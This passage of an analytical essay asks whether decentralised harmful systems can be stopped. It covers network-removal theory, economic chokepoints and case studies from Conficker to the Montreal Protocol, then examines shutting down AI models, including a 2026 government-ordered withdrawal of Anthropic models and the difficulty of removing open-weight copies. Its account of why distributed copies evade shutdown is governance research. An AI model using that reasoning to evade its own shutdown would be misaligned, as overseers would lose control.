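A year later, Cohen, Erez and colleagues worked out the theory of targeted removal in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001). As in the example of the hundred hubs, the attack lowers the highest degree in the network and takes links away from every node that was attached to a hub. With an exponent of 2.5, their equations imply that removing the top 1 per cent of nodes destroys about 22 per cent of the links, and that removing about the top 6 per cent breaks up the network.

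Cohen and colleagues found that near the threshold where a network breaks apart, the typical distance between two nodes grows with the square root of the number of nodes still connected, rather than with its logarithm. For 10,000 nodes, ignoring constants, that means roughly 100 steps instead of 7. A process that depends on fast communication could therefore fail before the network breaks apart.

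In all these attacks, the attacker has a complete map of the network. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* examines what happens without one, using a model of the internet whose biggest hub had 1,458 links. Missing that hub made the attack drastically less efficient. The condition that someone can locate the process and tell which parts matter is therefore hard to meet, because an authority that finds most of the important nodes may still achieve very little.

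### The same links, wired differently

The formula for *k* uses only the number of links each node has. It leaves out where the hubs are because it assumes that nodes are linked at random, but engineers plan where to lay cables.

*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) examined Abilene, an American academic network that published exact details of its equipment. Its core was a sparse mesh of very fast connections between routers (the machines that direct traffic) in eleven cities. Hubs, meaning routers with a great many links, existed only at the edge of the network, where they gathered traffic from local users.

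A router can process only so much data per second, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, which encourages operators to combine traffic before sending it far. Routers with many links therefore tend to be at the edge of the network, where losing one cuts off its local users and hardly anyone else.

Doyle and colleagues showed how much the wiring matters by comparing small model networks with the same set of node degrees. One had its hubs in the middle, as the scale-free theory expects. Another followed Abilene's design and could carry more than a hundred times as much traffic. They then deleted routers one at a time, always choosing the most damaging one left, and let the traffic find new routes. The network with central hubs was fragile. Even after substantial damage, the Abilene-like network carried more traffic than the network with central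 hubs had carried intact.

This is a serious objection to the idea that the internet has a few physical machines whose loss would break it apart. It weakens the results in the table less, because Albert and colleagues mapped links between separately run networks, not between routers. Hyperlinks between web pages differ from both, since nothing physical limits how many a page can have. One system may therefore have hubs at one level and none at another, so anyone who wants to stop it must first know which level the harm depends on.

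Doyle and colleagues found that the internet's main weakness is parts that stay connected and misbehave. Its protocols cope much better with the loss of parts, whether through accident or attack, because the remaining parts detect the loss and route traffic around it. Worms, viruses and floods of junk traffic travel by the same mechanisms as ordinary traffic, so a harmful process that uses the internet is also hard to stop by removing parts of the network.

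### How common are such hubs?

Researchers also dispute whether scale-free networks are common. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) applied the same statistical tests to 928 data sets on biological, social, technological and other networks. Only 4 per cent met the strictest standard for a scale-free pattern, and 49 per cent showed no evidence of one. In 88 per cent, a log-normal distribution, which can also have a long tail of high degrees, fitted at least as well as a power law.

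Defenders of the older view reply that a real network's finite size can hide the pattern it would show if it kept growing. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) uses methods from physics to look for that pattern and finds it in many of the networks it tests. In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) thinks the two camps are partly talking about different things, one about idealised networks of unlimited size and the other about actual data. He follows the principle that whether a network has a heavy tail, meaning some nodes have far more links than most, matters much more than whether the tail fits an exact power law.

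Holme's principle is the right one for anyone trying to break a particular network. The network with a hundred hubs and two kinds of node is not scale-free by any definition, but it is still fragile. Broido and Clauset undermine the assumption that an unfamiliar network will have this weakness. They also found little sign that degrees become steadily more unequal as networks get larger, and Cohen and colleagues' near-100-per-cent threshold requires that they do.

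Technological networks came closest to the scale-free pattern. Among them, 28 per cent met the second-strictest standard, including about half of a series of internet maps like those Albert and colleagues had used. No social network met it. A campaign against a technical system therefore has a better chance of finding hubs whose removal would stop the network than a campaign against a movement or a loose criminal market. Doyle's objection still applies, so the campaigners would have to check how the hubs are wired.

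### Removal against regrowth

The network models described so far measure what is left of a network after nodes are removed. But many harmful processes replace the nodes they lose, so it matters how quickly nodes are removed as well as how many.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the copies of a harmful program double every two days, a continuous growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.347 a day. If the authorities remove copies at a continuous rate of 0.25 a day, enough on its own to eliminate 22 per cent of them daily, the number of copies still grows at about 0.097 a day. At that rate, a thousand copies become about 77,000 in 45 days.

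At a removal rate of 0.5 a day, the number of copies shrinks at a rate of 0.153 a day, so 1,000 copies fall to about one in 45 days. Doubling the effort makes a failing campaign succeed because copies are then removed faster than new ones appear.

Even then, one copy is only an average. If copies multiply and disappear independently of one another, there is still about a one-in-four chance that some remain on the 45th day. If the authorities stop after 20 days, when fewer than 50 copies are left, the total is back at 1,000 within nine days. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the last copies are as easy to find as the first.

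Slowing the program's growth can have the same effect as removing copies faster. If a repair to the software it exploits halved the program's growth rate, the original removal rate of 0.25 a day would be enough, although reducing 1,000 copies to one would take about 90 days. This arithmetic underlies Critch's preference for changing the conditions that every participant faces.

### Chokepoints in the world economy

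The number of links is a poor guide to a node's importance when nodes do different things. A factory with only a dozen customers may make a component that nobody else can make and that a whole industry needs to keep running. That factory is a chokepoint, though it has too few links to be a hub. Some nodes are both, and a government may have legal power over one that a saboteur would have to destroy.

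Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how this power arises. Firms build economic networks for efficiency, and each newcomer tends to join the network that most others already use. As a result, exchange that began among scattered parties ends up flowing through a few intermediaries. Governments with authority over those intermediaries can collect the information that passes through them. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. These governments can also deny others access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

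Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks wanted something faster and safer than telegrams, and nobody had planned to create a control point for world finance.

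Farrell and Newman argue that to cut others off from a network, a state needs jurisdiction over a central hub and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. The United States has both in finance, where it can usually act together with its European allies. It could make American internet companies hand over information, but when Farrell and Newman wrote, it had no comparable way to make them cut other countries off. SWIFT's headquarters are near Brussels, but the European Union's financial regulation was too fragmented for it to use SWIFT in this way unless its members agreed unanimously.

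Excluding one user from a hub is more selective than removing the hub. In Albert and colleagues' experiments, removing a hub took it away from everyone who used it. A government can instead order a bank or a messaging service to refuse one customer and serve the rest, which is far less disruptive. But the rest of the network stays intact, so the excluded customer may be able to work through an intermediary.

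Some markets have no single point of control. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many buyers and sellers. Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly for this kind of control, not just a leading position in the market. His examples include AI chips, the dollar, which features in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, and the refining of rare earths, about 90 per cent of which takes place in China.

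Geography can also create chokepoints. About 97 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic travels through roughly 300 cables. Farrell and Newman recount that in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near the Egyptian coast, disconnecting large parts of the Middle East and South Asia. Doyle's description of traffic rerouting smoothly around damage evidently holds better within a well-connected country than between some continents.

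### Why using a chokepoint weakens it

Users stay with a hub only as long as leaving would be worse for them. Every use of a chokepoint, or even a credible threat to use it, makes staying look less attractive. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication. When the United States cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips.

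Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT after the Ukraine crisis of 2014. Vladimir Putin replied that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems, and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Russia was later reported to be interested in a payment system based on a blockchain, a shared ledger that needs no central authority.

Substitutes may still be slow to arrive. The network effects that created the hub also protect it, because a rival system is of little use until many others join. Farrell and Newman expected early European attempts to build financial channels outside American reach to have little practical effect in the short term. They thought the departure of allies threatened American power more than the efforts of Russia or China did, because the allies were more likely to control important hubs or be able to build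 credible alternatives.

If governments often use a chokepoint in ordinary disputes, it may have lost much of its effect by the time they need it to stop a catastrophe. But if they never use it, they may be unfamiliar with it and slow to operate it, and other states may doubt that anybody would dare to close it.

### When the network responds

In a standard removal experiment, the surviving nodes do nothing. Doyle's model lets traffic take new routes but doesn't let anyone build new links. Real participants do build them, and a network just below the threshold needs very few to reach it again. After the loss of all 100 hubs in the earlier example, about twenty new links placed at random among the 9,900 survivors would bring the average number of onward nodes back to the threshold of 1. Restoring a large giant component would take more links, but the attacker still has to keep watching for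 new ones. Participants who expect another attack may also avoid relying on hubs, so the same method could work less well the second time.

A map of who supplies whom today also leaves out the firms that would enter the market if prices rose. Whether a part is a chokepoint depends on how long those firms would need to replace it. Removing a component that takes ten years to copy may give an authority time to deal with the wider process, but removing a service that a competitor can offer next week gives it almost none.

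The models also leave out the harm caused by removing nodes, although the nodes whose loss would break up a network most are often the ones that most people rely on. Shutting down a payment system to stop one harmful use would also stop wages, food deliveries and hospital supplies. In the earlier inequality, choosing a target that raises *p*, the chance of success, may raise *K*, the cost of the attempt, by even more.

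## What happened when authorities tried to stop earlier decentralised systems?

Governments, companies and groups of volunteers have tried to stop several decentralised systems whose participants could move, hide or rebuild. None of these efforts worked as cleanly as a company withdrawing its own product, but some came close, and one treaty ended most of a worldwide industry.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), built one of the largest botnets of its time. It began to spread in November 2008 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but one security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009.

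The Conficker worm infected computers in nearly every country, but all of them needed somewhere to collect their orders. Each machine calculated a new list of 250 internet addresses every day and tried to contact them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, point out that the operators had to register only one address on the list, while defenders had to block every one. Every address must be listed by the registry that manages its ending, such as .com or .cn. The registries were therefore a chokepoint for Conficker, although they had nothing to do with the worm.

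The security company FireEye, working with Microsoft and others, had already tried this method against another botnet, Srizbi. FireEye kept ahead of the criminals for about two weeks, then ran short of money, and the criminals regained control. Microsoft, anti-virus companies and academic researchers later formed the Conficker Working Group with the registries and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. No government ran the group, and many of its members were volunteers.

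According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, the worm's author responded with a new version that calculated 50,000 addresses a day under more than a hundred domain endings, many of them country codes. The Conficker Working Group had less than three weeks to arrange for organisations in over 100 countries to help with blocking these addresses. Country-code registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, as SecurityWeek reported, and local laws sometimes hindered the work.

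Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so if the group had missed one address, about 1 per cent of the machines would have contacted it that day. But the new version also let infected machines update one another directly, and some members of the group suspected that the long list was a decoy to keep them busy.

The group kept the operators from controlling most of the botnet. But small errors in March 2009 let them move nearly a million machines to the new version, and in April they used it to sell fake anti-virus software. Close to a million people paid $50 to $100 for the software before police in several countries arrested members of the ring in 2011. The blocking may not be the only reason the damage wasn't worse. The Rendon Group notes that the botnet's author did not seem to have tried his hardest, and that the publicity may have scared him off.

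Cutting off the operators did not remove the worm from infected machines. A year after it appeared, 5 to 13 million were still infected, which the group considered its biggest failure. The defenders had directed many of the blocked addresses to their own servers, which recorded the infected machines that connected. Asghari and colleagues used these records to track the decline in 62 countries until September 2014, when nearly a million machines were still infected. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year, halving about every year and a half.

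Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster there. In many countries, the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. The remaining victims had little reason to act once the botnet had no operator. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

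### GameOver Zeus and Mozi

GameOver Zeus, which appeared in 2011, used a peer-to-peer design in which infected computers took commands from one another instead of from a central server. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the botnet had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers. Criminals used it to steal banking passwords, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million.

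Researchers at Dell SecureWorks explain that a machine that could not reach any others tried a list of calculated addresses instead, much like Conficker's. Blocking only the connections between machines, or only the calculated addresses, would have left the other route open. The criminals had also spread their equipment over half a dozen countries, as the deputy attorney general said when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the operation against them.

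The takeover began on 30 May 2014. Police forces from more than ten countries took part, along with security companies, registries and the Shadowserver Foundation, which supplied some of the equipment. A federal court in Pittsburgh authorised the FBI to redirect the infected machines to substitute servers, which gave the operation a legal basis that the volunteers fighting Conficker had lacked. Prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with helping to run the botnet, but he was not caught.

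In July, the U.S. Department of Justice reported that all or nearly all of the active machines were communicating only with the substitute server, and that the number of infected machines had fallen by 31 per cent (*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*). The department was describing its own operation, but outside researchers also found that the takeover had held. Krebs on Security (2014) quoted one researcher as saying that the original botnet was still locked down and that its operators seemed to be rebuilding from scratch.

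Dell SecureWorks spotted the operators' new version on 10 July. It relied on central servers instead of a peer-to-peer network, which made it easier to attack than the original. The company took over one of the new version's addresses, and only 177 infected machines contacted it in twelve hours. That count is a minimum, because the program could choose from 1,000 addresses a day, but it is tiny compared with the original network.

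Asghari and colleagues were less impressed, and called it a tug of war rather than a definitive takedown. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, the substitute servers still recorded about 1.9 million internet addresses, although a single machine can appear under several. About 15 per cent of them also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6 per cent when compared day by day, still far more than chance would produce, so machines left over from one botnet were apparently easy to infect with another.

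A third botnet, Mozi, survived something very like an off-switch. It emerged in 2019 and infects home routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023, somebody sent the infected devices a program that removed Mozi and installed itself instead. Nobody has established whether the sender was Mozi's makers or the Chinese authorities. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports that ten months of monitoring in 2025 found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day. Other researchers had counted between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

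Those counts used different methods, so they do not prove that the kill program had no effect. But Mozi continues to spread even though nobody seems to be maintaining it any more. Each infected device holds a copy of the program and searches for other devices with the same old flaws. As long as a few infected devices and many vulnerable ones remain, the botnet can replace the devices it loses. Mohammed and colleagues also identified a set of long-lived "supernodes" that keep the network connected, which might give a future campaign better targets.

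### Bitcoin mining in China

When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, the authorities had undisputed power over the sites they wanted to close. Miners are computers that compete for new bitcoin by trying to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's shared ledger. They compete by guessing the answer to a puzzle, so mining power is usually measured in guesses per second. An exahash is a billion billion guesses.

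No company runs the Bitcoin network, but its software automatically adjusts the difficulty of the mining puzzle. The puzzle gets easier when miners leave and harder when they join, which keeps the total payout roughly steady. If half the miners stop, each of the others soon earns about twice as much bitcoin as before.

Worldwide mining power fell immediately after the ban. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it reached a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 194, close to its level before the ban, so roughly 70 per cent had been lost at the low point, though estimates for a single day are rough. In February 2022 it set a record of 248.

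Many miners had moved. The United States' share of the total rose from 22 per cent in June 2021 to 38 per cent in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share reached 18 per cent in August 2021, then declined after power cuts, higher taxes and a crackdown on unregistered miners.

Other miners had apparently stayed in China. The country's recorded share of worldwide mining power dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 per cent in September. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that anyone could have rebuilt so much hidden capacity in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had disguised their location by routing their connections through other countries. The centre gets its locations from mining pools, groups of miners who share their winnings, and the pools in its sample covered only 32 to 38 per cent of worldwide mining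 power. The worldwide total is therefore much more reliable than any one country's share.

The Chinese government continued to restrict virtual currency mining. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported a notice that prohibited new mining projects and made enforcement part of local governments' energy-saving assessments. Eleven authorities, including the central bank, issued the notice, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). In 2022, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told data centres to sign pledges not to mine, and threatened those that broke them with special electricity prices and damage to their official credit record.

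Mining in China continued despite the 2021 ban. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1 per cent in late 2025, the third largest in the world. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), which summarises a Reuters investigation, attributes the return to cheap electricity and surplus data-centre space in provinces such as Xinjiang. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) shows the share falling to 12.2 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. That is about 115 exahashes per second, nearly four times what the Cambridge researchers recorded in September 2021, although newer machines guess faster, so the number of machines may not have grown.

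The Chinese government said it wanted to save energy and cut carbon emissions. The ban partly achieved the first aim by pushing much of the industry out of the country. Its effect on emissions is more doubtful, because the Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the move abroad made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. China never said it was trying to stop Bitcoin, but if that had been the aim, the ban would have failed within six months.

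Mining has since fallen in most major countries at once because the price of bitcoin halved between October 2025 and mid-2026. Worldwide mining power fell by about 12 per cent from its December peak. Philpot, who works for a company that sells services to miners, attributes this mainly to poor profits and partly to firms converting their sites to AI. The decline was much smaller than the one in June 2021, but miners could not avoid the low price by moving to another country. A national ban can also fail to reduce mining within the country that imposes it. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026 while its estimated mining power rose, probably because the state does most of the mining there itself.

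### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, consists mainly of programs stored on Ethereum, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain. Unlike a mining site, it has no single building or power line to shut off. Users pay a fixed sum into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new account, using a cryptographic proof that they made a deposit. The proof does not reveal which one. In 2020, the developers gave up their ability to alter the core programs, so nobody could change them or shut them down.

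On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions that prohibited Americans from using Tornado Cash. It said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a hacking group run by the North Korean state. Tornado Cash's programs kept running, but companies reacted quickly. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, removed the project, and the issuer of a digital dollar froze its coins in the sanctioned accounts. The service's own website also went offline.

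The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis found that deposits fell by 68 per cent in the thirty days after the sanctions. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found a lasting decline in the volume of transactions and the variety of users. This is a large effect for an order that could not alter the programs themselves. Law-abiding users had strong reasons to leave, since an exchange might refuse money that had passed through a sanctioned service. Their departure also reduced privacy for the remaining users, because a mixer hides each user among the others.

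The companies and individuals who add transactions to Ethereum's ledger could also refuse Tornado Cash transactions. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) found that 46 per cent of blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, came from participants who intended to comply with the sanctions. The affected transactions still entered the ledger, but took 85 per cent longer on average. If each block has a 46 per cent chance of excluding a transaction, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85 blocks instead of one. Refusal would have to be practically universal to stop a transaction, since even if 99 per cent refused, the wait would average a hundred blocks, or about twenty minutes.

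Determined criminals could therefore still use Tornado Cash. In November 2023, American and European authorities seized Sinbad, a mixer with ordinary operators and servers that Lazarus had been using. By March 2024, the analysis firm Elliptic was reporting that Lazarus had returned to Tornado Cash. The sanctions had driven away many users who feared the law, but were less effective against Lazarus, the group they were meant to stop.

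Six users had sued the Treasury over the sanctions, and on 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allowed the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person or organisation had an interest. The judges held that the unalterable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude anyone else from using them. Being unalterable had therefore put the programs outside the statute, as well as making the service technically hard to stop. The court acknowledged that Congress could change the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025.

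Prosecutors had more success against the software's developers. A Dutch court sentenced one, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in May 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges. Such cases may discourage others from writing similar software, but they cannot stop software that already runs without its authors.

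### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Hundreds of millions of people used products containing them, too many for any authority to inspect. But relatively few companies owned the industrial plants needed to make the chemicals. The American company DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply.

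Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country eventually joined. At first it required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the scientific evidence and the substitutes improved, governments tightened the terms twice, requiring industrial countries to stop almost completely by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

Several provisions made joining the treaty more attractive than staying out. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Richer countries also paid into a fund that has spent several billion dollars helping poorer ones convert their factories. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants. In the ten-firm example, the equivalent would be to charge firms that continue and pay firms that stop.

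Industry could also switch to other products. DuPont had resisted regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would phase out CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. Some of the first substitutes still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to cut back in 2016.

The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the Montreal Protocol has eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. According to a 2022 international scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. But during the phase-out in the 1990s, smugglers sold large quantities of CFCs in the United States and Europe, where legal supplies had become scarce while factories elsewhere were still allowed to make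 them.

A more serious violation came to light in 2018. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, since 2006. Its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily, but from about 2012 it fell only half as fast. Montzka and colleagues, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain such a rise, so unreported production was more likely. The pattern of measurements suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

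The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers and reported in July 2018 that eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheap. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with wind models, to trace an extra 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase in emissions. The rest remained unexplained, partly because many regions have no suitable monitoring station nearby.

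China inspected factories and prosecuted some of those responsible. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Most of what remains escapes from foam and equipment made long ago. The timing does not prove that the inspections caused the fall, but Park and colleagues found in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had also dropped back to their earlier level, as one would expect if factories there had stopped.

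### Why the results differed

| System | Main chokepoint | Largest effect | What survived or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Registries of internet names | Operators lost most of the botnet | Nearly a million infected machines after six years |
| GameOver Zeus | The routes machines used to receive commands | Operators lost nearly all active machines | Many infected machines and a much smaller successor |
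| Bitcoin mining | Sites inside China | About 70 per cent less mining worldwide | Full recovery in about six months |
| Tornado Cash | Companies and websites around the programs | Deposits down 68 per cent in a month | The programs and some criminal users |
| CFCs | Chemical plants and international trade | Nearly all production ended | Illegal CFC-11, later much reduced |

Cutting communications works against harms that depend on communication. A botnet that steals passwords is of little use to criminals once they can't collect the passwords, so the machines could stay infected without much immediate damage. A mining site or chemical plant operates without outside instructions, so authorities had to close enough of the sites and keep them closed.

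Whether closures lasted depended heavily on how each departure affected the remaining participants. In bitcoin mining, every closure raises the other miners' earnings, which helps fund new mining to replace what was lost. In a mixer, every departure makes the service less useful to the remaining users. CFCs were closer to mining, since scarcity raised the value of the remaining supply and made smuggling profitable. But manufacturers could buy substitutes, which limited what they would pay for the banned chemicals. Bitcoin miners have no substitute product to make, although some of their sites can now earn more from AI.

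The treaty also covered every country, while China's ban applied only within its borders. A CFC producer that wanted to relocate would have found similar rules, or soon expected them, almost everywhere. Detection mattered as well as coverage, because the factories behind the CFC-11 emissions were in a country that had joined the treaty. The gas spread through the atmosphere, so scientists outside China could measure it without anyone's permission. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, could escape notice for a while by making their connections appear to come from another country.

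Only the operation against GameOver Zeus resembles an off-switch as defined earlier. It took effect within days and the original botnet stayed under control, but it worked because courts, companies and police forces in many countries acted together, so no single party controlled the outcome. The Montreal Protocol had a far larger and more lasting effect, but its final deadline for CFCs came 23 years after it was signed. The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer was thinning gradually and could recover. The same approach would be too slow to stop a process that did irreversible harm within weeks.

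These cases are famous partly because a powerful organisation made a serious effort and somebody measured the result. They leave out decentralised harms that local authorities dealt with quietly and those that nobody seriously tried to stop. The cases are therefore enough to refute the claim that a decentralised activity cannot be stopped, but not to estimate how often an attempt would succeed. Most of the opponents were also after money, and could give up when the work became unprofitable or dangerous.

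## Can AI systems be switched off once many parties run them?

An AI model can start out with a single owner, unlike botnets, mining sites and CFC plants, which already had many owners when authorities tried to stop them. If the model's developer keeps the weights and serves the model from computers it controls, every use goes through that company, and a government needs to order only that company to shut the model down.

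### One order to one company

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from two of its models. One was Claude Fable 5, released worldwide three days earlier. The other was Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and a smaller group of users. Kahn (2026) reported just after midnight, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the company had disabled both models for everyone.

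According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the order came after Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal, with new safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

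The shutdown worked because customers had never had a copy of either model. Their software sent requests to Anthropic's computers, so customers had nothing to run once Anthropic stopped answering. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, but that added only three more companies, all American and easy to find. Anthropic also chose to obey the order, keeping the models off even though it called the order a misunderstanding and disputed the reasoning.

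The order was blunt partly because it relied on export controls, which govern who may receive a technology, so it had to deal with nationality. A power designed for halting models, such as the one proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act, would not. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig's legal guide for affected businesses, points out that people reach a model through office tools and autonomous agents as well as by logging in. An American firm's software might therefore pass on a foreign employee's request without anyone noticing. Anthropic cut off all its users instead of trying to sort them by nationality, although by its own account it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

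The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so it identified no fault for Anthropic to fix. Anthropic also argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but if it was right, the order stopped two products and left the ability that worried the government available in others.

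Those other models also made the shutdown less disruptive, because customers could move their work to Claude Opus 4.8 or to a competitor, though some had to change their software first. A government would find it much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals or banks could not replace. In the longer term, countries that have seen Washington cut off a leading model have a stronger reason to build their own, a drawback similar to the one that Farrell and Newman describe for SWIFT.

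Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who noted that American attempts in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption generally failed. The comparison fits models with published weights much better than it fits Fable 5, because encryption software was easy to copy and nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could copy Fable 5.

### What a download hands over

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest of these models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so they fit on a single two-terabyte drive. Downloading them from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection.

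Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Scientific American distinguishes open-weight from open-source AI because a release of weights may not include the training data or a full account of how the developer made the model. Someone with the weights can run and retrain the model even if they can't rebuild it from scratch.

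Deleting the model's files from Hugging Face would only slow down people who don't already have them, and changing the licence would do even less. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required large businesses to display the model's name, and Kimi K3 came with different terms. New terms may give a developer grounds to sue a company that breaks them, but they cannot change copies the company has already downloaded, and people who plan to commit crimes with the model are unlikely to follow them.

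Finding every copy of a model is also much harder than finding most of them. Suppose 200 organisations each hold a copy, and an authority has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and shutting down each one. It can expect to miss about 20, and its chance of shutting down all 200 is less than one in a billion. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each copy, its chance of shutting down all 200 would be only 13 per cent.

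The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January. The lag is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the leading open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

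The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests, compared with four to six on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the public figures may understate the gap.

If the gap in these figures holds and developers keep publishing their best work, a government that withdraws a closed model would gain only a few months before a comparable one could be downloaded. For Fable 5, the delay may have been only weeks, since Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in mid-July, scored close to it on popular benchmarks. A few months could be enough to fix the software vulnerabilities that the closed model had found, but withdrawing the model would not stop the ability to find them from spreading.

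### What a copy still needs

Running an AI model requires loading its weights onto suitable chips. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as a compatible machine. Eight of these chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the whole model. Few individuals own such hardware, so many users rent time from a hosting company or pay Moonshot for access, which Moonshot can keep selling after giving the weights away.

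Each of these arrangements leaves a possible chokepoint. A hosting company can close an account within hours if it knows which one to close. Payment companies can make it harder for that customer to rent machines elsewhere. Refusing to sell someone new chips takes much longer to have an effect, because the installed ones keep working for years. Cutting off the electricity works at once, but other people may be using the same supply. A large model also needs people who know how to run it, although the tools Moonshot published reduce the skill required.

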